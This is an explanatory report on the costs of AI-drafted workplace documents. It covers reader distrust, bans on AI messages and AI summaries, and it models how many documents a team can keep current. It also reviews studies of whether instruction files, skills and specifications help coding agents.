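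According to Axios, health care providers in the BetterUp survey complained that patients sent them long AI-generated reports with diagnoses based on fitness tracker data. Those complaints are anecdotes, but a clinic could check them with the same logs.

A company that already counts how many people open a document may also be able to log how long it stays on each person's screen. Screen time is an imperfect measure because people leave files open during lunch. The company could also ask a sample of readers whether they had to contact the author, search elsewhere or redo something, which would capture extra work that no log records. A company needs its own figures because a medical message usually has one main reader and is used only briefly, while a policy may have hundreds of readers over several years.

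### Distrust of the label and faults in the text

Readers may spend extra time on an AI-drafted document because the text is poor or because they distrust anything written with AI. The two causes need different remedies, and experiments from 2026 show how strong an effect distrust can have.

Samuel Meyers and colleagues studied how managers treat an employee who has used AI. According to Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, the researchers first paid people to write a social media post and report how many minutes it took. Detection software then classified each post as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarized. Managers recruited for the experiment saw only that classification, never the post, and had to either rely on the worker's reported time or pay to verify it.

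A manager who relied on an honest report earned $1.50, and one who relied on an exaggerated report earned nothing. Verifying guaranteed $1.00. If a manager thinks the report is honest with probability *p*, relying on it earns $1.50 × *p* on average, which exceeds $1.00 only when *p* is above two-thirds. Below that, a manager who cares only about the money should verify.

In the first study, with 392 full-time managers, the probability of relying on the report was 68% when the worker had written the post, 24% when AI had generated it, and 11% when the worker had plagiarized it. Managers would therefore have paid to check 32 of every 100 reports from people who wrote their own posts and 76 of every 100 from people who used AI, even though only the label differed.

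The managers judged a claim about working time without reading any AI-written text, so the result doesn't measure the quality of such text. They had some reason to be suspicious, because a person who generates a post in one minute has more room to exaggerate than a person who spent 20 minutes writing it. Dolan reports that the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the worker was, but this suspicion could still explain the gap. In an office, the equivalent claim would be "I checked every step of this procedure", and a colleague who knows that AI drafted the procedure may decide to check every step again.

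The penalty persisted among managers who used AI themselves, and the importance of the task made no difference. Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, reports that five of the six studies were games with real money, and that in the sixth, academic supervisors assessed their graduate students' actual work. The penalty remained even when employees had permission to use AI. It shrank to statistical insignificance only when the organization explicitly encouraged AI use, which does not prove that it disappeared.

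Other research separates the effect of the label from the effect of the text more directly. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of trust in research summaries, reviews experiments in which readers preferred AI-written answers when they didn't know the source, then liked them less once they did. It also cites an experiment in which readers rated identical texts far higher when they were labeled as human-written. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers editing scientific abstracts made fewer changes to AI-generated ones and found them more readable, as long as they weren't told the source. These results suggest that short AI-written texts of a familiar kind can take readers less effort than human-written ones.

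How readers react to AI drafting also depends on the subject. Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon studied reactions to emails that managers wrote with AI. Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI* reports that 40% of respondents considered managers sincere when AI had contributed heavily, against 83% when it had contributed a little, but that people were more forgiving when the email was about facts. HR Dive says Coman and Cardon's warning concerns messages meant to maintain a relationship, where employees expect empathy. A procedure for restoring a backup only gives information, so its readers will probably mind AI drafting less than they would in a message of condolence.

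An organization can separate the two causes by testing its own documents. It could take ten procedures written by hand and ten drafted with AI, remove every sign of their origin, and ask staff who don't know the procedures to carry out a task from each. If the AI-drafted ones take longer or lead to more mistakes, the problem is in the text. The organization can then give a second group the same procedures with truthful labels. If the gap between the two kinds widens, the additional delay or mistakes come from distrust. Rewriting will help if the problem is in the text, but if it is distrust, it would be more useful to name the person who checked the document and say what they checked.

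### Limits on AI-written messages

By autumn 2026 some employers had begun to restrict AI-written messages between colleagues. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Business Insider report about the head of a technology recruiting company who banned AI-written internal messages after employees flooded her with Slack messages they had plainly generated with AI. Another chief executive had threatened earlier in the year to fire the next person who sent unedited ChatGPT text. Two cases don't establish a trend, and neither account includes any measurement of whether messages became shorter or clearer afterwards.

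A ban on AI drafting makes senders put in the effort of writing long messages themselves, and somebody who has to type eight paragraphs will often find that two are enough. But a ban is hard to enforce, and it targets the origin of the text, while readers usually complain about length and missing substance. It also forbids the edited two-page version in the example above, which took the least time of the three.

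Bans may also encourage concealment. Meyers and colleagues, according to Tangermann, worry that employees caught between pressure to use AI and the loss of trust will stop disclosing that they use it. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of how AI obscures performance at work, describes people who already hide their AI use. They spend time looking for telltale AI phrasing in their drafts and inserting deliberate errors so that the text will pass as human, none of which helps the reader.

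Encouraging AI use appears to reduce the trust penalty, but Liebscher told Jacobs that "indiscriminate encouragement" is among the strongest predictors of employees producing workslop. Both can be true because a policy can make managers less suspicious without improving the documents. If it does only that, readers will check less even though they have more reason to. BetterUp found that 41% of employees had leaders who encouraged AI without explaining how or why to use it.

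A rule about the finished document avoids most of these difficulties. An employer could require the sender to have read every line, to state in the first sentence what the reader has to do, and to keep a procedure to two pages unless somebody approves a longer one. Such a rule also covers bloated memos written without AI, and a reader can tell whether the sender followed it without guessing whether AI wrote the text.

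### Whether AI summaries cancel the cost

Many readers will respond to an eight-page document by asking an AI tool for a summary. In the example, suppose each of the 40 colleagues reads a three-minute summary instead of the AI draft. The readers then spend 120 minutes and the manager 20, for a total of 140. That is 240 minutes less than the handwritten version took, and also less than the edited draft took.

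The summaries save time only if they keep what matters. Suppose one omits a sentence saying that contractors outside the country need approval from the legal department. A manager who relies on it grants access too early, and colleagues spend four hours undoing the mistake. That cancels the 240 minutes saved, before counting any harm from the exposed data. Governing documents are especially vulnerable to such omissions, because the only part that applies to a reader may be a one-line exception in eight pages.

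Summaries work well for deciding whether a document is relevant, but they do little for workslop, which Jacobs describes as often missing critical context. If the manager never said which contractors the procedure covers, a summary can't include that information unless the summarizer makes it up.

If forty colleagues each ask for a summary, they may also get forty slightly different versions of the same rule, none of which the author has seen. It is safer for the author to write one short version, check it against the original and send that. Often the author will then find that the short version can replace the original.

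In *The Fabricated Front*, a project lead at a software company says that AI note-takers can miss tasks assigned during a meeting. The study describes a feedback loop in which the notes give people a reason to skip meetings, leaving fewer attendees who can challenge the AI's account. Another person quoted in the study writes instructions to a colleague as if prompting an AI model, assuming she will paste them straight into one.

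The same could happen with a policy that everyone knows only from summaries. Staff would no longer notice errors in the full text because nobody would be reading it. But the full text would still be in force, and a coding agent that loads it at the start of a session would work from sentences the staff had never seen.

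## Working out how many documents a team can keep current

The number of documents an organization holds depends as much on how many it removes as on how many it drafts. Research done long before AI tools could write a policy suggests that organizations add rules more slowly as the rules accumulate, but that people seldom have a reason to remove old ones.

### Rules and paperwork before AI

Schulz (1998) tested whether bureaucratic rules lead to more rules, using a record of rule-making over time at a large US research university. The university made new rules more slowly as the number of existing rules grew. Schulz attributes this to learning. As rules cover more situations, staff can settle more problems with existing rules and meet fewer unfamiliar problems that might lead to new ones.

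A university that writes fewer rules each year, say 20, then 15, then 10, still has 45 more after three years unless it drops some. Schulz's explanation also concerns the need for rules, not the effort of writing them. It should still apply to a team that writes a procedure only when something unfamiliar happens, but it gives little reason to expect a slowdown when a manager asks an AI tool for a complete set of procedures because that takes only an afternoon.

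*The Dynamics of Rules* (March, Schulz and Zhou, 2000) studies how Stanford University's written rules were created, revised and eliminated. It treats each change as a response to a problem or an event, such as a new government regulation. *Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016) uses archives and interviews at Gasunie, a Dutch gas network company, to trace how external rules lead an organization to write its own. A team therefore only partly controls how many documents it writes. If a regulator demands a procedure for reporting data breaches, somebody has to write one, even if the team already has more documents than it can maintain.

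But growth is not inevitable. *Weber and legal rule evolution*, a study of every section of a regional water law over 90 years, found that both the number of sections and the amount of text declined. The law repeatedly grew gradually and then shrank rapidly. Most of the growth came from revisions to existing sections rather than new sections.

Research on workplace safety gives the clearest account of why organizations add procedures and documents faster than they remove them. In 2018, Rae and colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarizes the two imbalances that Rae and colleagues identified: adding a safety task is easier than removing one, and accidents and outside pressure regularly prompt additions, whereas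 occasions to review and drop tasks are rare. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* quotes Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, a research fellow at Griffith University in Australia, as saying that people in the organizations his group studied demanded strong evidence before removing a safety activity but none before adding one.

In the talk *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan (2020), one of the researchers behind the term, describes a company that required drivers to fill in a form with their route and planned breaks. The company later installed a system that tracked every vehicle around the clock, but drivers went on filling in the form. When Provan asked why, staff first defended the form and then conceded that they probably didn't need it anymore. At a mining site, Provan and the staff went through a month of risk assessment cards, about 8,000 in all.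 Only two identified a hazard, and the same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine.

Raheemy and colleagues looked for such cases more systematically, by holding three focus groups with safety practitioners and visiting 11 construction sites. One superintendent complained that managers "just add stuff without actually seeing if it works". A safety coordinator said of documents the company still distributed, "We have not touched this for quite a while." *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a summary by the Australian professional body AIHS, quotes a coordinator as saying that a generic policy still in place "does not match what we actually do now".

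These interviews explain how outdated paperwork survives but not how fast paperwork grows, because the researchers didn't count documents over time. Safety may also be an extreme case, since questioning a safety form carries risks that deleting a rule about file names doesn't. Provan says that people who question these forms worry they'll seem not to care about safety, or are told that everyone will go to jail if an accident follows.

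Schulz's findings are compatible with the safety research because Schulz measured how often new rules appear, while the safety researchers asked why old ones remain. An organization can write fewer new rules each year while its total keeps growing. In software documentation, the documents that remain also need updating. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, report that developers maintain introductory README files far less actively than code, often writing them early and later making only small changes such as repairing links.

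### A simple model of capacity

A team can use three numbers to estimate how many documents it can keep current. The following model illustrates this with invented figures and doesn't come from any of these studies.

Sustainable stock = H × T / h

H is the number of hours a month the team actually spends reviewing documents, T is the number of months between reviews of the same document, and h is the average number of hours per review. A review includes checking the text against current practice, asking whoever knows the answer, making corrections and getting them approved.

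Suppose the payment team and its neighboring teams spend 40 hours a month on reviews, each review takes two hours, and they want to check every document every six months. They have 240 hours for reviews in six months, enough to keep 120 documents on schedule. They now have 60 documents. The table shows how long they would take to reach the limit, depending on how fast they draft and retire documents.

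| New documents per month | Retired per month | Hours per review | Limit | Months from 60 documents to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 120 | 30 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 120 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 240 | 25.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 120 | Never |

Doubling the number of new documents more than triples the growth of the stock, from two a month to seven, because the teams still retire three. A small increase in output also raises growth by a larger percentage. If AI drafting raised output by 4.6%, as in the first analysis of the Copilot trial, the teams would write 5.23 documents a month instead of 5 and reach the limit after 27 months instead of 30.

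The third row shows the result if AI both doubles the drafting rate and halves review time. The limit rises to 240, but the teams reach it in about 26 months, four months sooner than they would without AI. This happens because faster reviewing raises the limit only once, while faster drafting adds extra documents every month.

The teams could also spend more hours on reviews. But with seven more documents each month, the monthly review workload would keep rising by about 2.3 hours (7 × 2 / 6) each month. After two years, they would need 56 more hours a month than at the start, which is more than their entire original budget. If the hours, schedule and review time stay fixed, the stock stays within the limit permanently only if retirements catch up with new documents before the stock reaches that limit.

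Retirements may catch up with new documents without a deliberate policy. The table assumes that the teams retire three documents a month however many they have. If they instead retire 5% of the stock each month, which is also three documents at the start, retirements increase as the stock grows. With five new documents a month, the stock levels off at 100, below the limit of 120. With ten, it passes the limit after about 11 months and levels off at 200. Halving the review time would then solve the problem permanently, because it would raise the limit to 240.

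A team should therefore check in its own records whether it retires more documents as its stock grows. The safety research suggests this often doesn't happen, because few events prompt anyone to remove a document. The history of the water law suggests retirements may come in bursts, so a team that retired 36 documents last year may have done so in a single week before an audit and retired none since.

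### How many documents are stale between reviews

Even a team that keeps to its schedule will have some stale documents, because facts change between reviews. Suppose every correct document has the same small chance of going stale each month, at a rate λ (lambda), and that each review finds and corrects every stale document. The chance that a document is still correct *t* months after its last review is then e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole period between reviews and subtracting the result from 1 gives the average stale share:

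Stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With λ = 0.02, roughly 2% of correct documents go stale each month, or 21% in a year. On average, about 6% of documents are stale if the teams review each one every six months, and 21% if they review each one every 24 months.

The formula also shows that when a team exceeds its limit of 120 documents, the time between reviews of each document gradually increases, because the same 40 hours have to cover more documents.

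| Documents | Months between reviews | Average stale share | Stale documents at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 3% | 2 |
| 120 | 6 | 6% | 7 |
| 240 | 12 | 11% | 27 |
| 480 | 24 | 21% | 99 |

When a team doubles its documents without adding hours, the number of stale ones roughly quadruples, because twice as many documents can go stale and each stays stale for about twice as long. A team that goes from 120 documents to 480 with the same hours goes from 7 stale documents to 99.

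Some documents go out of date much faster than others. Suppose that half of the 120 documents describe things that change often, such as server settings, and have a λ of 0.035, while the other half have a λ of 0.005. If the teams review everything every six months, 6.8 documents are stale on average. If they review the first half every four months and the second half once a year, they still do 20 reviews a month, but the average number of stale documents falls to 5.8. The gain is modest, but the only extra work is sorting the documents into two groups.

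The formula also assumes that reviewers find every error, which is doubtful for quick reviews with AI. Suppose such a review takes one hour instead of two, and the teams use the time saved to check all 120 documents every three months. They could then miss about a third of the stale documents at each review and still have no more stale documents on average than with thorough reviews every six months.

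This works only if a document missed in March has the same chance of being caught in June. An AI tool that checks only whether a command exists will miss the payment team's old undo command at every review, because it still runs. Errors of this kind will accumulate however often the team runs the tool.

### How developers maintain instruction files

Version control records every change to instruction files, so they show how much upkeep documents get in practice. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They started with a list of projects that coding agents contribute to and excluded those with fewer than five stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, then took the main instruction files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from the rest.

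The developers of these projects did revise their instructions. Depending on the agent, between 59% and 67% of the files changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The median time between changes was about one day for Claude Code and Codex and about three days for Copilot. The researchers also read 100 commits made after a file's creation and found that 92 changed the instructions, not just the layout or background notes.

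Of the 100 commits, 66 added instructions, 32 corrected existing ones and 19 deleted some, and some commits did more than one of these. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for all three agents. The median Claude Code file had 485 words, so ten edits that each added 57 words and deleted 15 would almost double its length.

In the model, longer documents take more hours to review and go stale faster, since a document with twice as many statements has about twice as many that can become false. Suppose the teams' original 60 documents doubled in length, and this doubled both the review time and λ. The limit would fall from 120 documents to 60, and the average number of stale documents would rise from about two to about seven, even if nobody created a new document.

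Developers may keep adding instructions because they see quick results. In one project, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 61% of the relevant AI-written lines broke an indentation rule before it was added to the instruction file, and 11% did afterwards. In a second project, violations fell from 20% to 8%. These results come from two projects without a comparison group, so they don't prove that adding the rule caused the improvement. Still, the feedback is uneven, as it is in workplace safety: a developer who adds a line may see the agent's work improve the same day, while one who deletes an obsolete line usually sees no difference.

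#### Readability and missing subjects

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also measured how hard the files are to read, using the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text. A document that averages 15 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 48. The median scores were 42 for Claude Code files and 44 for Copilot files, both rated "difficult", and 51 for Codex files, rated "fairly difficult". The researchers propose the term "context debt" for instructions that have become too opaque for the people working with the agent to maintain.

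The scores are weak evidence of such debt, as Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues partly acknowledge. The formula was designed for ordinary prose, and it gives high scores to lists of short commands even if a newcomer wouldn't understand them. When one researcher rated 100 files as easy, normal or hard without seeing the scores, the ratings barely matched them (a correlation of 0.19). Some low-scoring files gave the fullest explanations of how the software fits together. A team that wants to know how long its documents take to review should time a few reviews instead of calculating a readability score.

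The researchers also recorded which subjects each file covered in a sample of 332. Testing appeared in 75.9%, details of how to write the code in 70.8% and the structure of the software in 68.1%. Security appeared in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 253 Claude Code files, found security in even fewer, 8.7%, but the two samples differ too much to show a trend.

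These projects may rely on code review or automated scanners for security, so the gap doesn't prove that they neglect it. But a file with only one line on security counted as covering it, so coverage may be thinner than 14.8% suggests. A small, well-maintained set of documents can still lack an important instruction, so a team that retires documents to stay within its limit should leave room for subjects it has yet to cover.

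An AI model can help find such gaps. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to label the same files, it identified 98% of those that covered security, but only 60% of the files it flagged actually did. A person would have to check the flagged files, but could be fairly confident that the rest had nothing on security.

### Why a company study found so little upkeep

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, found a very different pattern in private repositories belonging to 27 companies, where developers had saved 73.8% of the AI configuration files once and never changed them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, quote this as a figure for 441 company repositories, but only 217 of those contained any such files, and the analysis of changes over time covers 196 repositories for about 14 months.

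Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that only 0.5% of the repositories abandoned their AI configuration. Repositories with more elaborate setups made more changes in total, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of files. This supports the suspicion that upkeep doesn't increase to match a larger number of files, at least over the first year or so. In repositories with only basic instructions and settings, an average of at most 1.5 people had contributed to the files, so upkeep there often depends on one person staying in the job.

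The 73.8% figure and the finding that most instruction files change repeatedly can both be true, because the two studies counted different sets of files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues looked only at main instruction files. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also counted settings, saved commands, skills and descriptions of specialized agents. For example, a project might have one main instruction file that developers have edited eight times and three saved commands that nobody has changed since the first day. All of its main instruction files have changed, but 75% of its configuration files have not.

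The projects differ too. The first study selected public projects where agents were already contributing, while the second used private company code, where a team may keep its current procedures in an internal wiki and rarely open the instruction file. Some of the files classed as never modified were also new, and a file added a month before the 14-month study ended had little time to change.

Finally, a file with several changes may have received all of them in its first week. The earlier study of Claude Code files cites research that found a burst of edits to README files followed by a decline. If instruction files follow the same pattern, some may be edited five times in their first few days and then ignored for a year. Such a file would still count as changed in more than one commit, with a median of about a day between changes. The published figures don't show how many files fit this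 description.

### Whether an unchanged file is neglected or still correct

A file that hasn't changed isn't necessarily stale. Suppose developers add files at a steady pace over 14 months and never look at them again. If λ is 0.02 per month, about 13% of the files are stale at the end. If λ is 0.05, 28% are. The 73.8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many files are wrong unless one also knows how quickly the facts change. Xu and Wu report that a checker run on 356 public repositories flagged references to missing code in the instruction files of 23.0% of them, but that is a share of repositories, not files, and covers only one kind of error.

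A recently edited file isn't necessarily correct either. Someone can add a line about a new tool without rereading the other 40 lines. The outdated test command in pyflow's instruction file remained through two later edits in the same way.

Developers also correct stale instructions between scheduled reviews, when they happen to notice them. Xu and Wu describe a skill at Supabase, a database company, that for 13 days included instructions for agents to use conventions from an old version of React, a toolkit for building web pages, after the developers had moved to a newer one. For 24 days, an instruction file in the repository for OpenAI's Codex included an instruction for agents to update a document that somebody had already deleted. Both errors lasted far less than the six months between reviews in the model, so a team whose members notice and report errors may have fewer stale documents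 than the formula predicts. But these examples come from large, active projects, and Xu and Wu could measure how long the errors lasted only because somebody eventually fixed them.

Version histories don't show whether an unchanged file has been neglected, because a review that finds nothing wrong adds no entry. A team can fix this by recording each review's date and reviewer, even if the text stays the same. The record also shows how many hours the team spends on reviews, which may be well below the 40 it planned.

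The same team can estimate its own λ from a sample. Suppose it draws 50 documents at random from those that were last confirmed correct 12 months ago, checks each one against current practice and finds that 11 are stale. The stale share *s* is 22%, and with *t* = 12:

λ = −ln(1 − s) / t = −ln(0.78) / 12 ≈ 0.021

With a sample of only 50 documents, the 95% range is about 0.011 to 0.036. A team that reviews 120 documents every six months would therefore have between 4 and 12 stale ones at any time. At two hours per document, checking the sample takes 100 hours, or two and a half months of the team's review time. That time isn't wasted, because the team would have had to review those 50 documents anyway.

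## Deciding whether agents need another specification or instruction file

A team that can barely keep its existing documents current should add another only if it improves agents' work enough to justify the work of maintaining it. In most controlled tests, instruction files did not measurably help coding agents finish more tasks, and some made the work more expensive. Short instructions helped most when they included something an agent couldn't easily find out, such as a convention that contradicts most of the existing code. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software projects.

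### Four options

When an agent makes a mistake, its team can write nothing, add a line to the instruction file, write a skill or write a full specification.

| Option | When it suits | When the agent reads it | Example from the payment team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The mistake is rare and cheap to fix, or the answer is already in the code | Never | The agent once misspelled a button |
| One line | A short fact or convention affects many tasks | Every session | Use the new refund code, even where older files use the old code |
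| Skill | An occasional task takes several steps | When a task fits the description | How to refund a batch of duplicate charges |
| Full specification | People need to agree on a large change before anyone builds it | While building that change | How customers will split one payment between two cards |

*Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, a guide for programmers, distinguishes prompts that tell an agent to do a specific task from general conventions it should always follow. Conventions usually belong in an instruction file, and step-by-step tasks usually belong in a skill. Course slides from UT Austin recommend putting rules that concern only one folder in an instruction file inside that folder, rather than in the project's main file.

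### Specification-driven development

In specification-driven development, a person and an AI model agree on a written description of a feature before an agent writes the code. Two well-known tools are Kiro, a code editor from Amazon, and Spec Kit, a free toolkit from GitHub. Kiro generates three files for each feature: the requirements, the technical design and a list of tasks for the agent. Spec Kit starts with a "constitution" of principles for the whole project. For each feature, it then generates a specification, a plan and a task list, often with further files on research, data structures and interfaces.

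Birgitta Böckeler, a software developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried Kiro and Spec Kit for *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025) and objected to how much text they produced. Kiro turned a small bug into four user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants) with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit created many files that repeated each other and the existing code. Böckeler would rather have reviewed the code, and the agent didn't follow all of the text.

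Supporters reply that a misunderstanding is much easier to correct in a paragraph than in finished code, and that people can check each file before the agent starts the next step. They can also point out that nobody has to use the full process for a small bug. Kiro, for instance, has a chat mode that skips the specification.

Both sides can be right, because they are thinking of changes of different sizes. Suppose a specification takes 30 minutes to read and correct, and the kind of misunderstanding it can prevent takes three hours to repair. The specification saves time on average if it prevents such a misunderstanding in more than one in six cases (30 ÷ 180). A vague request for a large feature may well be misunderstood that often, but a one-line bug fix won't be.

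The team also has to decide what to do with the files once the feature is finished. If it builds four features a month with Kiro and keeps every file in force, it adds 12 documents a month, more than the fastest drafting rate in the capacity model above. If it deletes the files or marks them as historical, they need almost no upkeep.

### Whether instruction files help agents finish tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on real programming tasks with no instruction file, with one written by an AI model and, where one existed, with the one written by the project's developers. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether the agents' code worked. They took 300 tasks from popular Python projects without instruction files and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects that had them. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code with four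 models.

AI-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the popular projects and by 2 points on the lesser-known ones. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be due to chance, but the gap of about 4 points between developers' files and AI-written ones is statistically significant. AI-written files raised the cost of running the models by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, and developers' files raised it by a little under 20%.

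The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a Python tool, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which accounts for much of the extra cost. When the researchers removed the advice on testing from AI-written files, GPT-5.2's cost per task fell by 16% on the popular projects and 21% on the others, with no significant change in success. Most of the AI-written files described how the project was organized, but this didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

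The AI-written files may not have helped because they repeated the project's existing documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation, the AI-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A team with almost no documentation may therefore benefit from a generated file that would not help a team with a good README.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report savings instead in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had Codex recreate 124 pull requests (proposed code changes) from ten projects, once with the developers' AGENTS.md and once without. None of the pull requests changed more than 100 lines. With the file, the median time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the median number of output tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure and charge for text) fell by 17%. The researchers looked through 50 results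 to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, but they didn't test whether the code was correct.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested both Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects, in 288 scored runs. With the developers' context file, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53% to 56%, while Codex's fell from 59% to 57%. Neither change is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, and that detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

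Khatri also examined tasks where the agent's code had failed only a few tests. In one, the code was supposed to renew a login before it expired, but the agent wrote code that reacted only afterward. The failures came from poor design or faulty details, and no fact about the project would have prevented them. But one file did contain a useful warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished in about a quarter less time. This result is based on five tasks and could be due to chance.

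*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable results. An earlier version, *Do Agent Rules Shape or Distort?*, describes how the researchers collected 25,532 rules from 679 public instruction files and tested them in more than 5,000 agent runs. Rules raised success by 7 to 14 points, but randomly chosen rules helped as much as rules selected by experts. When the researchers tested rules one at a time, every rule that helped was a prohibition, such as a ban on changing unrelated code, and every rule that did harm was an instruction to do something.

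### Why the tests disagree

| Study | Comparison | Task success | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | AI-written file or none | 0.5 to 2 points lower, not significant | Cost up 20% to 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Developers' file or none | 2.4 points higher, not significant | Cost up by just under a fifth |
| Lulla and colleagues | Developers' file or none | Not measured | Median time down 29%, output tokens down 17% |
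| Khatri | Developers' file or none | About 2 points higher or lower, not significant | Little change overall |
| Zhang and colleagues | Collected rules or none | 7 to 14 points higher | — |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Output tokens made up less than 1% of all tokens in Lulla and colleagues' runs, because an agent reads far more than it writes. Median total token use was about 1% higher with the instruction file. An instruction file can therefore make an agent faster without making it cheaper to run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, found the same general pattern, in which improvements in one part of an agent system often fail to change whether it completes the task.

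The studies also used different tasks. An agent making a change of under 100 lines may spend much of its time learning how the project works, and a file can save a large share of that time. On a harder task, most of the work is designing the solution, so a file may help less. Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because one tested Codex and the other Claude, and different tasks are difficult for each agent. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex.

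A file's usefulness also depends on who wrote it and whether its content is new to the agent. A model that writes an instruction file from the code can include only what another agent could find in the same code, whereas a developer can add decisions that aren't written down anywhere. Random rules helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but they can't have done so by supplying the right facts. Perhaps the presence of rules made the agent more careful in general. If so, a team would get the same benefit from its first few rules and gain little by adding more.

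Most of these tests also don't measure whether a rule gets the agent to choose one working solution over another, which is a major reason for writing rules. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) describes an experiment in which all the existing code followed one pattern but the developers wanted another. Agents adopted the new pattern in none of 60 trials without guidance, 38 of 60 with only a code example, and 59 of 60 with a written rule. In separate trials, they adopted it every time when the rule was in an instruction file. Almost all the code passed the hidden tests whether or not it followed the new pattern, so a benchmark that counted only passed tests would have shown no benefit from the rule.

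*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of rules that developers had added to real skills, using requests where each rule applied. When models gave a single answer, adding the rule raised the share of answers that followed it by 41 percentage points on average. When agents carried out whole tasks, the share of correct final results rose by only 10 points on average, according to judges who didn't know which version of the skill the agent had used. Most of the gain in rule-following came from rules that named a command or file the old skill hadn't mentioned.

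### Human-written and AI-written skills

Skills have produced larger gains than instruction files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance and office work. Skills that people selected for each task raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, probably because models already know a lot about programming.

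The average overstates what a typical skill would add. While building the benchmark, Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the results with and without skills didn't measurably differ. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare skills, but it removed many cases in which a skill is useless. Agents still did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 remaining tasks. In some of these, the skill prescribed an elaborate method for a task the agent could have done more simply.

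Agents that wrote their own skills before starting a task did worse than agents with none. In the three combinations tested, self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while human-selected skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. Sometimes the agent failed to find the skill it had written. In other cases, writing the skill took effort away from the task, or the skill contained confident errors. *SoK* (2026) summarizes an earlier round of the benchmark that found a loss of only 1.3 points, so the size of the harm depends on the models and the method.

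These agents could only write down what they already knew. A manager who gives an AI tool the team's approval limits and asks for a clear procedure supplies information that the agent would otherwise lack. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about drafts in which a person supplies the facts and the AI only the wording. It is still a good reason not to ask an agent for a complete set of skills and save them all.

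More text didn't help either. Success rose 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills, but only 10.1 on tasks with four or more. It rose 19.0 points with short skills, 21.5 with standard-length skills and 0.7 with comprehensive ones. These figures compare different tasks, and harder tasks may have longer skills, so length may not be the cause. A better test would compare a short and a long skill on the same task.

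An agent may also fail to read a rule stored in a skill when it should. Wang and colleagues found that when agents could decide whether to open a skill, about half of the improvement in taking the required action remained. Opening a skill increased the tokens in a task by 50% on average. A rule that matters in nearly every session is therefore safer in the instruction file, which the agent always loads.

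### How many instructions an agent can follow

Many developers keep instruction files short because they expect agents to overlook rules in long ones. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The agents were told to put the comment "// @tracked" at the start of every function (a named block of code) they wrote or changed. They never added the comment without the instruction. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, changed the instruction's position, split the text among several files and added a contradictory instruction in another file. None of these changes had a detectable effect on how often the agents followed the instruction.

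The agents did follow the instruction less often as a session went on, with the odds of including the comment falling by about 5.6% for each additional function. At that rate, an agent that complied 90% of the time at first would comply about 83% of the time ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven, and McMillan noticed it only while analyzing the data. Still, the decline suggests that starting a new session may help more than moving a rule to the top of the file.

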